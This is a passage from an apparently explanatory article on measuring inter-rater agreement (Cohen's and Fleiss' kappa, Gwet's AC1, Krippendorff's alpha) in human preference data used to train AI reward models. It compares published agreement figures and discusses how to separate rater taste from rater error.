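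The reported skew is too small to explain this. Hosseini and colleagues also report that only about 70% of Qwen's outputs were hallucinated, and with that spread of labels, 94% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.87. One of the published figures may be wrong, or they may describe different samples. The benchmark's translation task shows the effect of skew more clearly. Raters agreed on 95.9% of Qwen's 200 translations, but kappa was only 0.58. Because 94% of the translations were hallucinated, kappa depends mostly on how the raters labeled the remaining dozen or so. DeepSeek-R1's labels were more mixed, with 32% correct, 12% incorrect and 56% hallucinated, and agreement of 92.2% gave a kappa of 0.87.

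Chance-corrected agreement is undefined when both raters give every item the same label. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people checked a chatbot's replies for rudeness and found none. Raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 100%, so the correction divides zero by zero.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that E should not climb toward 1 just because most items deserve the same label. Gwet's own measure, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The formula, as given in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, is:

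E = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k)

K is the number of labels, and π_k is the share of all votes that went to label k. This E is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks as the labels become more skewed. In the balanced set above, E is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the skewed set, E is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

So AC1 is higher for the skewed set, although the raters never agreed on a bad answer there. Two people who each call 95% of answers good without reading them would get an AC1 of about 0.90. AC1 removes the paradox by giving nearly full credit for agreement on the common label, whether or not the raters examined what they were labeling. That may be reasonable for trained doctors who have plainly examined every patient, but it makes AC1 a poor choice for finding out whether crowd workers read the answers.

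AC1 values also tend to be higher than kappas, but people still describe them with labels meant for kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the usual scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial", although both come from the same diagnoses. That scale is inappropriate for AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because the two measures are not comparable.

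Another remedy, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa), sets E to ½ for any two-label question, so it also equals 2A − 1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and PABAK for three experts who checked labels on records of AI agents at work. Reporting several measures at least lets readers see when they diverge.

For a plain forced choice, kappa, AC1 and PABAK all equal 2A − 1, so it doesn't matter which one is used. For skewed labels, the most useful thing to publish is the table of counts, which shows how often the raters agreed on the rare label. In the balanced set, both raters called 45 of the 55 answers bad that at least one of them had called bad. In the skewed set, there were ten such answers, and the raters agreed on none of them. A team that wants to know whether its raters notice bad answers should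 show them more bad answers.

### More raters, missing votes and graded scales

Cohen's kappa needs the same two raters throughout, but on most projects the raters change from item to item. Fleiss' kappa allows this, as long as every item has the same number of votes. It calculates the observed agreement A by averaging the agreement among each item's raters over all items, and the chance agreement E by summing the squared share of each label in the pooled votes, Σ_k π_k².

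Krippendorff's alpha also works when some items have three votes and others five. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two votes on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two votes in the dataset. The team chooses how much weight each kind of disagreement gets. If every mismatch counts as 1, alpha is very close to Fleiss' kappa. For scores from 1 to 100, the weight can be the squared difference, so that 50 and 52 count as almost the same score. This flexibility makes alpha well suited to crowd work, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). An item with only one vote contributes nothing because it has no second vote to compare.

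The weight given to each kind of disagreement can change the result. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), ten caregivers and specialists compared 400 pairs of AI-written dialogue for dementia care. Each pair received three votes, with three possible labels. Fleiss' kappa, which weights all disagreements equally, was 0.52. Alpha with ordered labels, which gives less weight to disagreements between neighboring labels than between opposite ones, was 0.59.

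Weighted kappa does the same for two raters on a graded scale. The quadratic version charges (i − j)² when one rater gives grade i and the other gives grade j, and compares the total charge with the total to expect by chance:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

Here w_ij is the penalty for a disagreement between grades i and j, o_ij is the share of items that got those two grades, and e_ij is the share expected if the grades were unrelated.

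On preference scales, squaring the differences can penalize raters who agree on the winner as much as raters who disagree. On a scale from −3 (A much better) to +3 (B much better), votes of +3 and −3 get a penalty of 36, and votes of +1 and −1 get a penalty of 4. Votes of +1 and +3 also get a penalty of 4, though both raters prefer B. Suppose two raters always pick the same winner, but one always calls it slightly better and the other always calls it much better. If A and B win equally often, the raters' weighted kappa is only 0.60. A team that trains only on the winner should also report how often raters agree on the winner.

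In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) measured agreement this way on an NVIDIA dataset that preceded the one described earlier and used similar rules. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes of three to five raters per pair. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest votes on each pair and removed pairs whose kept votes were still far apart, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with an average near zero. They took this as a sign that the data were reliable.

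The two higher figures are weak evidence of that, because such filtering can produce agreement from random votes. If five raters each tossed a coin between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better," at least three votes would always match, and the filter would keep those three. With three or four raters, a pair would either keep three identical votes or drop out because its average rounds to zero. Every remaining pair would show perfect agreement, and kappa would be 1. The filtered figures describe how consistent the training labels are after cleaning. The 0.489 is the figure to use for how well raters agree.

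Zhang and colleagues computed weighted kappa for the same project's separate helpfulness scores, using the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers as that rater's preference, and got 0.389. The raters seem to have agreed more when they compared the answers directly than when their preferences were inferred from their scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the scales differ, but this fits the earlier advice to ask for comparisons.

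### Counting ties, dropping them or splitting them

If raters have a tie button, the team has to decide how to count cases where one rater says "tie" and the other picks a winner. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports agreement with and without ties. Its 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to a set of questions called MT-Bench. On the first turn of the conversations, raters agreed 63% of the time across 721 votes with ties included, and 81% of the time across the 479 votes left after ties were removed.

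These counts seem to refer to comparisons between two people's votes. If so, both raters picked the same winner in about 388 cases and opposite winners in 91. Both said "tie" in 66 cases, and only one did in 176. The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted.

| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third label | 63% | 35% | 0.43 |
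| A tie is half a vote for each answer | 71% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Cases with a tie drop out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| A tie agrees with everything | 87% | 69% | 0.59 |

Chance agreement with three labels is 35% here, not 33%, because the raters used "tie" less often than the other two labels. Correcting for chance brings the results closer together but doesn't make them equal, because they measure different things. Agreement with ties dropped shows how often two raters who both see a winner pick the same one, but it excludes the third of cases in which at least one rater saw no winner. For a team that wants to know how often raters can tell answers apart, 81% is therefore the wrong figure, or at least an incomplete one without the share of cases dropped.

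Counting a tie as agreement with any label can hide much disagreement. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two language models judged pairs of simulated interviews. For one set of pairs, their agreement was 30.5% with ties as a separate label and 86.5% under this lenient rule, so exactly one judge had called a tie in 56% of the cases.

### How precise the figure is

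An agreement figure from a sample of pairs needs an interval around it. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. If the team has 500 pairs, it draws 500 of them at random with replacement, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all. It keeps all the votes for each pair it draws and computes kappa on the resulting sample. The team repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, then uses the range containing the middle 95% of the kappa values as the interval.

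The team should resample whole pairs because votes on the same pair are related. When raters rank several answers to one prompt, the resulting comparisons are highly correlated, as Ouyang and colleagues found, so the team should resample whole prompts instead. If it has only a few raters and wants to generalize to others, it should resample the raters as well.

For two raters and a forced choice, a formula gives nearly the same interval. The standard error of raw agreement is √(A(1 − A)/n), where n is the number of pairs, and the interval for kappa is twice as wide as the one for A. If raters agree on 58% of 60 pairs, kappa is 0.16 and its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.41. The raters may be guessing, or they may agree nearly as well as the researchers who compared summaries. With 1,000 pairs and the same agreement, the interval is 0.10 to 0.22, which excludes both possibilities.

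To claim that agreement is "near chance", a team needs the upper end of this interval to be close to zero. A kappa may fail to differ significantly from zero only because the sample was small. To show that kappa is within 0.1 of zero, a team with two votes per pair needs about 385 pairs, even if the observed value is exactly zero. More votes per pair narrow the interval considerably. Under the plan at the end of the previous section (2,000 pairs with five votes each), raters who all guessed would produce a kappa within 0.015 of zero at least 95% of the time.

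Computing agreement only on the undecided pairs is misleading because the team selected those votes for their disagreement. If it picks out the pairs that split three to two, agreement among those votes is 40% by definition and kappa is −0.20, even if 70% of all raters would favor one of the answers. The team needs fresh votes on the same pairs to find out whether agreement on them is near chance.

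Published intervals show how much sample size matters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models on three qualities, with 60 items in common. Weighted kappa was 0.80 for "soothe" (95% interval 0.58 to 0.90), 0.69 for "reframe" (0.39 to 0.85) and 0.40 for "endorse" (0.04 to 0.64). For "endorse", the experts may have agreed hardly at all or fairly well. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) has a much larger sample of 468 crowd workers and 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. The alpha between each worker's rating and the average of the others was 0.32 (interval 0.30 to 0.34), which is low but clearly above chance. It would probably be lower still between two individual workers, because averaging removes some of the noise.

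Small negative values call for the same caution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated analyses of financial reports, and the alphas clustered near zero, with a few below it. The paper interprets the negative alphas as cases where the experts disagreed more than chance would predict. But if raters' scores are unrelated, roughly half of all samples will give a negative alpha, so a value slightly below zero doesn't show that the experts held opposing standards.

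### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. For a forced choice, the kappa values on this scale are easy to convert back into raw agreement.

| Kappa | Label | Raw agreement on a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50–60% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 60–70% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 70–80% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 80–90% |
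| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 90–100% |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but still recommended the scale as a guideline. In practice, it is easily misleading. The MT-Bench votes above are "moderate" with ties as a label and "substantial" without them, and the interval for "endorse" runs from "slight" to "substantial." The labels also don't account for what the judgments are for. "Substantial" agreement would be alarmingly low for whether an answer contains a dangerous drug dose, while "fair" agreement may be all anyone could expect on which of two poems is nicer.

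A better benchmark is how well careful, qualified people agree on the same question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts rated conversations on 21 aspects of empathy, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58. For each aspect, the experts' agreement then served as the benchmark for crowd workers and language models. This standard is fair when even experts disagree, but if they disagree because the question is badly defined, the low benchmark makes everyone else look good.

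### Published figures for preference data

The 63% in the example above comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers compared their own choices with those of crowd workers on about 320 examples. A sample of that size gives an interval for kappa of roughly 0.15 to 0.37. The dataset left out the weakest preferences, which should have raised agreement. But the researchers suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

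The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time on which was safer, but only 61.7% of the time when a single question covered both.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement that looks high among recent figures. Three PhD students judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with ties allowed, and any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. Jin and colleagues contrast this with the 60% to 75% common in earlier work. Corrected for chance, the average agreement is 0.57 if the students never chose a tie and 0.68 if they chose one a third of the time.

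The rows up to 2023 in the table below concern much weaker models than today's, but later papers still use them for comparison. Where a source gives raw agreement A on a choice between two answers, the last column is 2A − 1, which is only approximate if raters could call ties. The weighted kappas are not strictly comparable with the rest.

| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | What counted | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
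|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Raters with raters | Best of four, two tasks | 38%; 46% | 0.17; 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Raters with researchers; researchers with researchers | Two summaries, indifferent votes excluded | 77%; 73% | 0.54; 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Raters who produced training data; other raters | Answers to the same prompt | 72.6%; 77.3% | 0.45; 0.55 |
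| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Crowd workers with researchers | Two answers, weakest preferences excluded | about 63% | 0.26 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 2023 | Mostly graduate students | Two answers, ties counted; ties dropped | 63%; 81% | 0.43; 0.62 |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowd workers | Helpfulness; safety; both in one question | 69.0%; 66.5%; 61.7% | 0.38; 0.33; 0.23 |
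| Zhang and colleagues, on the dataset MultiPref | 2024 | Four raters per pair | Graded scale with ties | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| Wang and colleagues, on HelpSteer2-Preference | 2025 | Three to five contractors per pair | Graded scale without ties, raw votes | – | 0.49 (weighted) |
| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | Three PhD students | Two answers, ties counted | 78% on average | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 2026 | Caregivers and dementia specialists | Three labels | – | 0.52 (Fleiss) |

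Most of the corrected figures lie between 0.2 and 0.6, with no clear trend over the years. Choosing better raters seems to explain less of the variation than one might expect. Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who produced their training data, but their unscreened group agreed with each other more. The financial experts, with alphas near zero, agreed less than any group of crowd workers in the table.

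The choice of pairs probably matters more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the same researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from one model and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a person. (They reached 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent.) On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A team can therefore raise its agreement figure by pairing good models with bad ones, without changing its raters or instructions. Preference data for training a strong model often pairs two answers from the same model, so we should expect low agreement there even from careful raters.

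## Finding out what a low agreement figure hides

The previous section described two datasets with 63% raw agreement. In the mild-favorites dataset, every pair has an answer that each rater picks with probability 75.5%. In the all-or-nothing dataset, raters all agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. A team could find the more popular answer on any pair in the first dataset by collecting more votes, but in the second it would waste most of those votes on pairs that have no favorite.

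### Three votes cannot separate them, but four can

Suppose each rater picks answer 1 of a given pair with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both formulas depend only on p(1 − p), so a team that knows the average agreement A can calculate that three raters will be unanimous (3A − 1)/2 of the time. At 63% agreement this is 44.5%, whatever the mix of pairs. A third vote therefore only makes the estimate of A more precise.

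Four raters split two to two with probability 6p²(1 − p)². Because this formula squares p(1 − p), its average depends on how much the pairs differ. In the dataset of mild favorites, p(1 − p) is 0.185 for every pair, so 20.5% of the pairs split evenly. In the all-or-nothing dataset, 74% of the pairs are coin tosses, which split evenly 37.5% of the time, and the others never do, so 0.74 × 0.375 = 27.8% of all pairs split evenly.

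| Votes per pair | Result | Mild favorites | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both agree | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | Unanimous | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | Unanimous | 32.9% | 35.3% |
| 4 | Three to one | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| 4 | Two to two | 20.5% | 27.8% |

With about 260 pairs and four votes on each, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to tell these two datasets apart.

Real datasets will usually fall somewhere in between. At raw agreement A, the share S of two-two splits has to lie between 1.5(1 − A)² and 0.75(1 − A), and the two examples sit at these limits. (With five votes per pair, S is 0.6 times the share of three-two splits.) S also puts a cap on the share of indistinguishable pairs. With κ = 2A − 1, the cap is:

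1 − κ² / (8S/3 + 2κ − 1)

If A is 63% and S is 24%, at most 58% of the pairs are indistinguishable. At that maximum, raters would prefer one output 89% of the time in each of the remaining pairs. But the same figures fit a dataset with no indistinguishable pairs, in which raters all agree on 14% of the pairs and prefer one output 68% of the time in each of the others. Four votes per pair can therefore put an upper limit on the share of indistinguishable pairs but can't determine the share itself.

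*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the general result for a large collection of coins, each with an unknown probability p of heads. Tossing each coin t times gives information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t. When a team numbers the answers in each pair at random, the odd powers add nothing new, which is why the third vote did not help. A fifth vote would only improve precision, but a sixth would separate the two explanations of the 24%.

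Two votes per pair are enough to interpret raw agreement of 50% on a large dataset. Tian and colleagues point out that if two tosses of the same coin match only half the time across a large collection, nearly all the coins must be fair. By the same reasoning, 50% agreement means that nearly all the pairs in the dataset are close to indistinguishable.

For anything above 50%, a team can estimate the distribution of p by finding the one that makes the observed vote counts most likely. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that when the number of votes per item, t, is small compared with the number of items, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suitable public data is rare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released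 2,582 prompts with sets of answers that at least ten people judged, which would support a much finer analysis than four votes.

### What the calculation assumes about raters

These formulas assume that each vote is a random draw from the same pool of people and that no rater influences another. Suppose a team gives every pair to two people who always prefer the short answer and two who always prefer the long one. Every pair then splits two to two and raw agreement is 33%, which independent draws from one pool could not produce in a large sample. A value of S clearly outside its limits is also a warning that these assumptions may not hold.

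MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, has four votes per pair, two from crowd workers and two from screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether the two groups are interchangeable. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

Interchangeable raters would also produce such cases by luck, so this may not be a conflict between experts and the crowd. Among mild favorites, if two pairs of interchangeable raters each agreed internally, they would oppose each other 17% of the time. MultiPref allows ties, so its figure should be lower. A better test would compare the number of response pairs on which the groups oppose each other with the number on which both groups are split between A and B. If the raters are interchangeable, the second count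 should be twice the first, but Jha does not report the second count.

Other evidence in the paper does suggest a real difference. Three language model judges each agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. Jha first suspected noise in the judges' verdicts, but withdrew the idea because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judges.

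### One pair at a time

Classifying a single pair takes far more votes. Five raters who are all guessing are unanimous one time in sixteen. In an all-or-nothing dataset of 2,000 pairs with five votes each, about 612 pairs will get unanimous votes, and raters will have guessed on about 92 of those.

A team needs about 47 votes on a pair to distinguish a 70% preference for one output from an even split (again with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power). It needs about 194 votes for a 60% preference and about 780 for a 55% preference. Collecting 47 votes on each of 2,000 pairs would take 94,000 votes, while the test that separates the two example datasets takes about 1,040. A team can therefore estimate what share of its pairs are indistinguishable, or at least put an upper bound on it, with far fewer votes than it would need to identify those pairs.

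The estimate for the whole dataset also changes how to interpret a single pair. A two-two split in the all-or-nothing dataset always means that raters overall are evenly divided, but in the dataset of mild favorites, three quarters of raters would choose the same answer despite the split. Tian and colleagues suggest using the estimated distribution as a starting point for each item and updating it with that item's votes.

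This is a reason to collect more votes on fewer pairs, at least for part of the data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing two AI models. When the total number of ratings is fixed, results could be more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item than with fewer ratings on more items. A team collecting training data also needs varied prompts, so it might get a few votes on most pairs and six or more on a random sample of several hundred.

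### Why raters diverge

The distribution of p shows how many pairs divide the group but not why, since guessing and opposed tastes can both give a p of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. They used the individual votes from MultiPref and the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores for the 12,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2, they counted a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about the winner and at least one rater expressed more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

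The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. To test the list, three of them labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately on the full set of causes for a pair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The columns below add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
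|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
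| Invented facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this for many pairs, but three features of the method weaken the general claim.

Their definition leaves out pairs on which raters leaned only mildly and in opposite directions, and these are the most likely to be indistinguishable. This may not matter much for MultiPref. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports votes for both sides on 45.6% of MultiPref's pairs, so the filter seems to have removed about one in seven of the pairs with split votes.

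The definition is also broad because one dissenter out of four is enough if anyone's preference was strong. In a dataset of mild favorites with four votes per pair, 67% of pairs would have at least one dissenter by chance. The share of pairs with strong preferences on both sides is better evidence of a divided public, and it was only 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers' explanation of the causes is the weakest point. They inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. They also labeled only the pairs on which raters disagreed, but answers from different models often differ in length even when all the raters agree. If 38% of the other pairs also differ noticeably in length, then length doesn't explain the disagreement. The samples are small too, so the 38% could easily be off by ten points.

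Agreement can also be low because raters never saw certain answers, which no such table can show. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. When such answers are missing, people who differ sharply over religion may have nothing to disagree about, and two answers can look indistinguishable because neither is what some raters wanted.

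### What reward models predict on diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs to see whether the margin between two answers shrinks when raters diverge. One model learned to predict helpfulness scores from the averaged scores in HelpSteer2. Its average margin between the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The margin was 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between, and 1.34 on the most divisive of those pairs, which had strong preferences on both sides.

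Language models acting as judges were no better. One named a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a winner, 43% of those where they agreed on a tie, and 76% of those where they had strong opposite preferences.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a method finds diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree, so 0.5 is chance. When they used a small reward-model margin to predict divergence, AUROC was 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref for their standard models and about 0.48 on HelpSteer2. A small margin from such a model therefore does not indicate where people disagree.

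They then trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In their mean-variance version, each answer gets an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. In this model, a rater's preference depends on the difference between two scores, one drawn from each answer's range. A difference of up to 0.5 points is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference. Training adjusts μ and σ until the predicted mix of labels matches the actual one.

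Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers. A standard reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16, from below chance to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref model predicted individual votes as well as the standard models did (66%), and the HelpSteer2 model was slightly worse (66% against 68%). A method with an AUROC of 0.65 still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive about a third of the time. That is accurate enough to choose pairs for people to examine, but not to sort a dataset automatically. As a trial, the researchers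 ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, one model had complied and another had refused.

Ties and strength of preference seem to matter for this. An older mean-variance method, which uses only the winner of each vote, reached 0.549 and 0.573. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain a limit of training on winners alone. In such a model the probability that answer 1 wins is:

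P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every μ and every σ by the same number leaves P unchanged, so the scale of μ and σ can't be determined only from which output won each comparison. In their experiments, μ and σ were also strongly correlated, which makes σ hard to interpret as disagreement.

Their remedy is to add two labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and one for whether it clears a high bar τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the probabilities of clearing these bars, then σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁. With bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has μ = 1 and σ = 1. If it clears the low bar 98% of the time instead, μ is still 1 but σ falls to about 0.5. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, as advised earlier, already provides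 one of the two bars.

On MultiPref, the extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73% to between 78% and 82%. However, Fang and colleagues took these labels from a strong reward model or from language models, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger source of labels. On a second test, PPE-P, a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same votes had the best accuracy, at 59.3%, compared with 56.3% for the version that did best on RewardBench.

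*Diffusion Reward Models* drops the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, so a model can predict one cluster of high scores and another of low ones. On HelpSteer2, the model predicted separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings. It also did so for 38% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, so separate predicted clusters are weak evidence that people are divided.

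### Labels that no reward model supports

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's HH dataset, seems to contradict the view that disagreement is mostly taste. HH has only one human label per pair, for helpfulness or harmlessness, so it can't show whether raters disagree. The study instead compared these labels with the choices of eight highly rated reward models. No model agreed with the human label on 7.1% of the pairs, and only one to three did on another 18.7%, so more than 25% of the labels had little or no support. The share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

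The two groups need different interpretations. If all eight models had chosen at random, none would have supported the label on 0.4% of the pairs, and one to three would have done so on 36%. The observed 7.1% with no support is far too high to be chance, so the models and the human raters do disagree on those pairs. But one to three votes out of eight are what we would expect if the models could not tell the two outputs apart either. Even a unanimous vote against the label does not prove the human rater wrong, since reward models trained on similar preferences may share an error, such as favoring longer answers.

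Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, 40 from each level of support. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers then coded the reasons for three sets of problem cases.

| Reason | No model supported the label, and the new majority rejected it | New majority called both answers bad | New raters disagreed |
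|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one mislabeled pair, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The human-preferred answer suggested board games again, while the rejected one offered dancing, hiking and cooking together. The 64% figure covers at most 40 pairs, all chosen because both the models and the new majority opposed the label, so it doesn't measure how common mistakes are in HH as a whole.

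The last column explains most of the apparent contradiction. Where the new raters disagreed with one another, only 2% of the cases involved a clear mistake, and 94% were due to subjective questions, criteria or thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs on which raters disagreed, and found mostly differences in taste. The 64% comes from labels that almost everyone else rejected, where we would expect to find mistakes. A team will therefore underestimate errors if it looks only at split votes and overestimate them if it looks only at rejected labels.

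"Different thresholds" is the largest entry in that column and the hardest to classify. It covers cases where raters saw the same flaws but judged them differently, for example when neither answer gave useful tips for cooling down and one was slightly better worded. Some of these pairs are probably indistinguishable, and the raters came up with a reason because the researchers had asked for one.

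### Can taste be told from confusion afterwards?

If only the vote totals survive, researchers can't tell whether low agreement reflects error or legitimate variation. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that they have to separate the two using individual labels, with the raters' identities attached, before combining them. Even then, missing labels can look like disagreement. One rater in that study had labeled only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the apparent disagreement with the others came from these gaps.

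With rater codes, a team can look for leanings that persist across pairs. Suppose each rater has judged 100 undecided pairs in which one answer is clearly longer. A rater who guesses has about a 95% chance of picking the longer answer between 40 and 60 times. If some raters pick it 80 times and others 20 times, they are not guessing, and the even splits come at least partly from opposed leanings. This check is feasible in MultiPref, where each rater judged about 225 pairs, of which about 90 would be diverging. HelpSteer2 has about 75 pairs per rater and perhaps 18 diverging ones, which is too few to identify one rater's leanings.

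A rater's stable leaning does not necessarily reflect taste. Some people who choose long answers want the detail, while others take length as a sign of quality and would change their minds if they checked the content. Showing raters the same pair again does not distinguish these two groups. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss raters who interpret "helpful" differently from other raters.

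When raters rank several answers, their rankings contain more information than single votes. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had five professional designers rank four AI-generated images for each prompt. It compared three statistics with their values under random ranking: how similar the designers' rankings were, how large the majorities were, and how often majorities formed a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On each of nine criteria, at least two of the three statistics ruled out random ranking. So the designers were not all guessing, but the result could come from either a weak preference shared by all five or two groups with different tastes. To find such groups, a team would also have to check whether the same designers side with each other on many prompts.

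Automatic rules for separating errors from subjective disagreement are less promising. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining disagreement as subjective. But it defines subjective disagreement as differences in grades that don't change which answer is preferred, as when one rater grades two answers good and normal and another grades them good and bad. This definition excludes raters who choose opposite answers because their tastes differ.

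Records of how people read are more informative, but not yet decisive. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found more agreement where raters reread the text, and more disagreement where they took long paths through it or looped back and forth. Raters who read less of an answer did not disagree more, which is evidence against skimming being the main cause of disagreement in that dataset.

The most direct method is to ask the raters. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, raters reviewed their own disagreements and classified them as errors, subjective differences or compatible answers. At first, their labels matched exactly on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The results might differ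 for preference pairs, and raters may give in out of politeness once they see a colleague's answer. A team can reduce that risk by having raters write down their reasons before they see anyone else's.

### A short diagnosis

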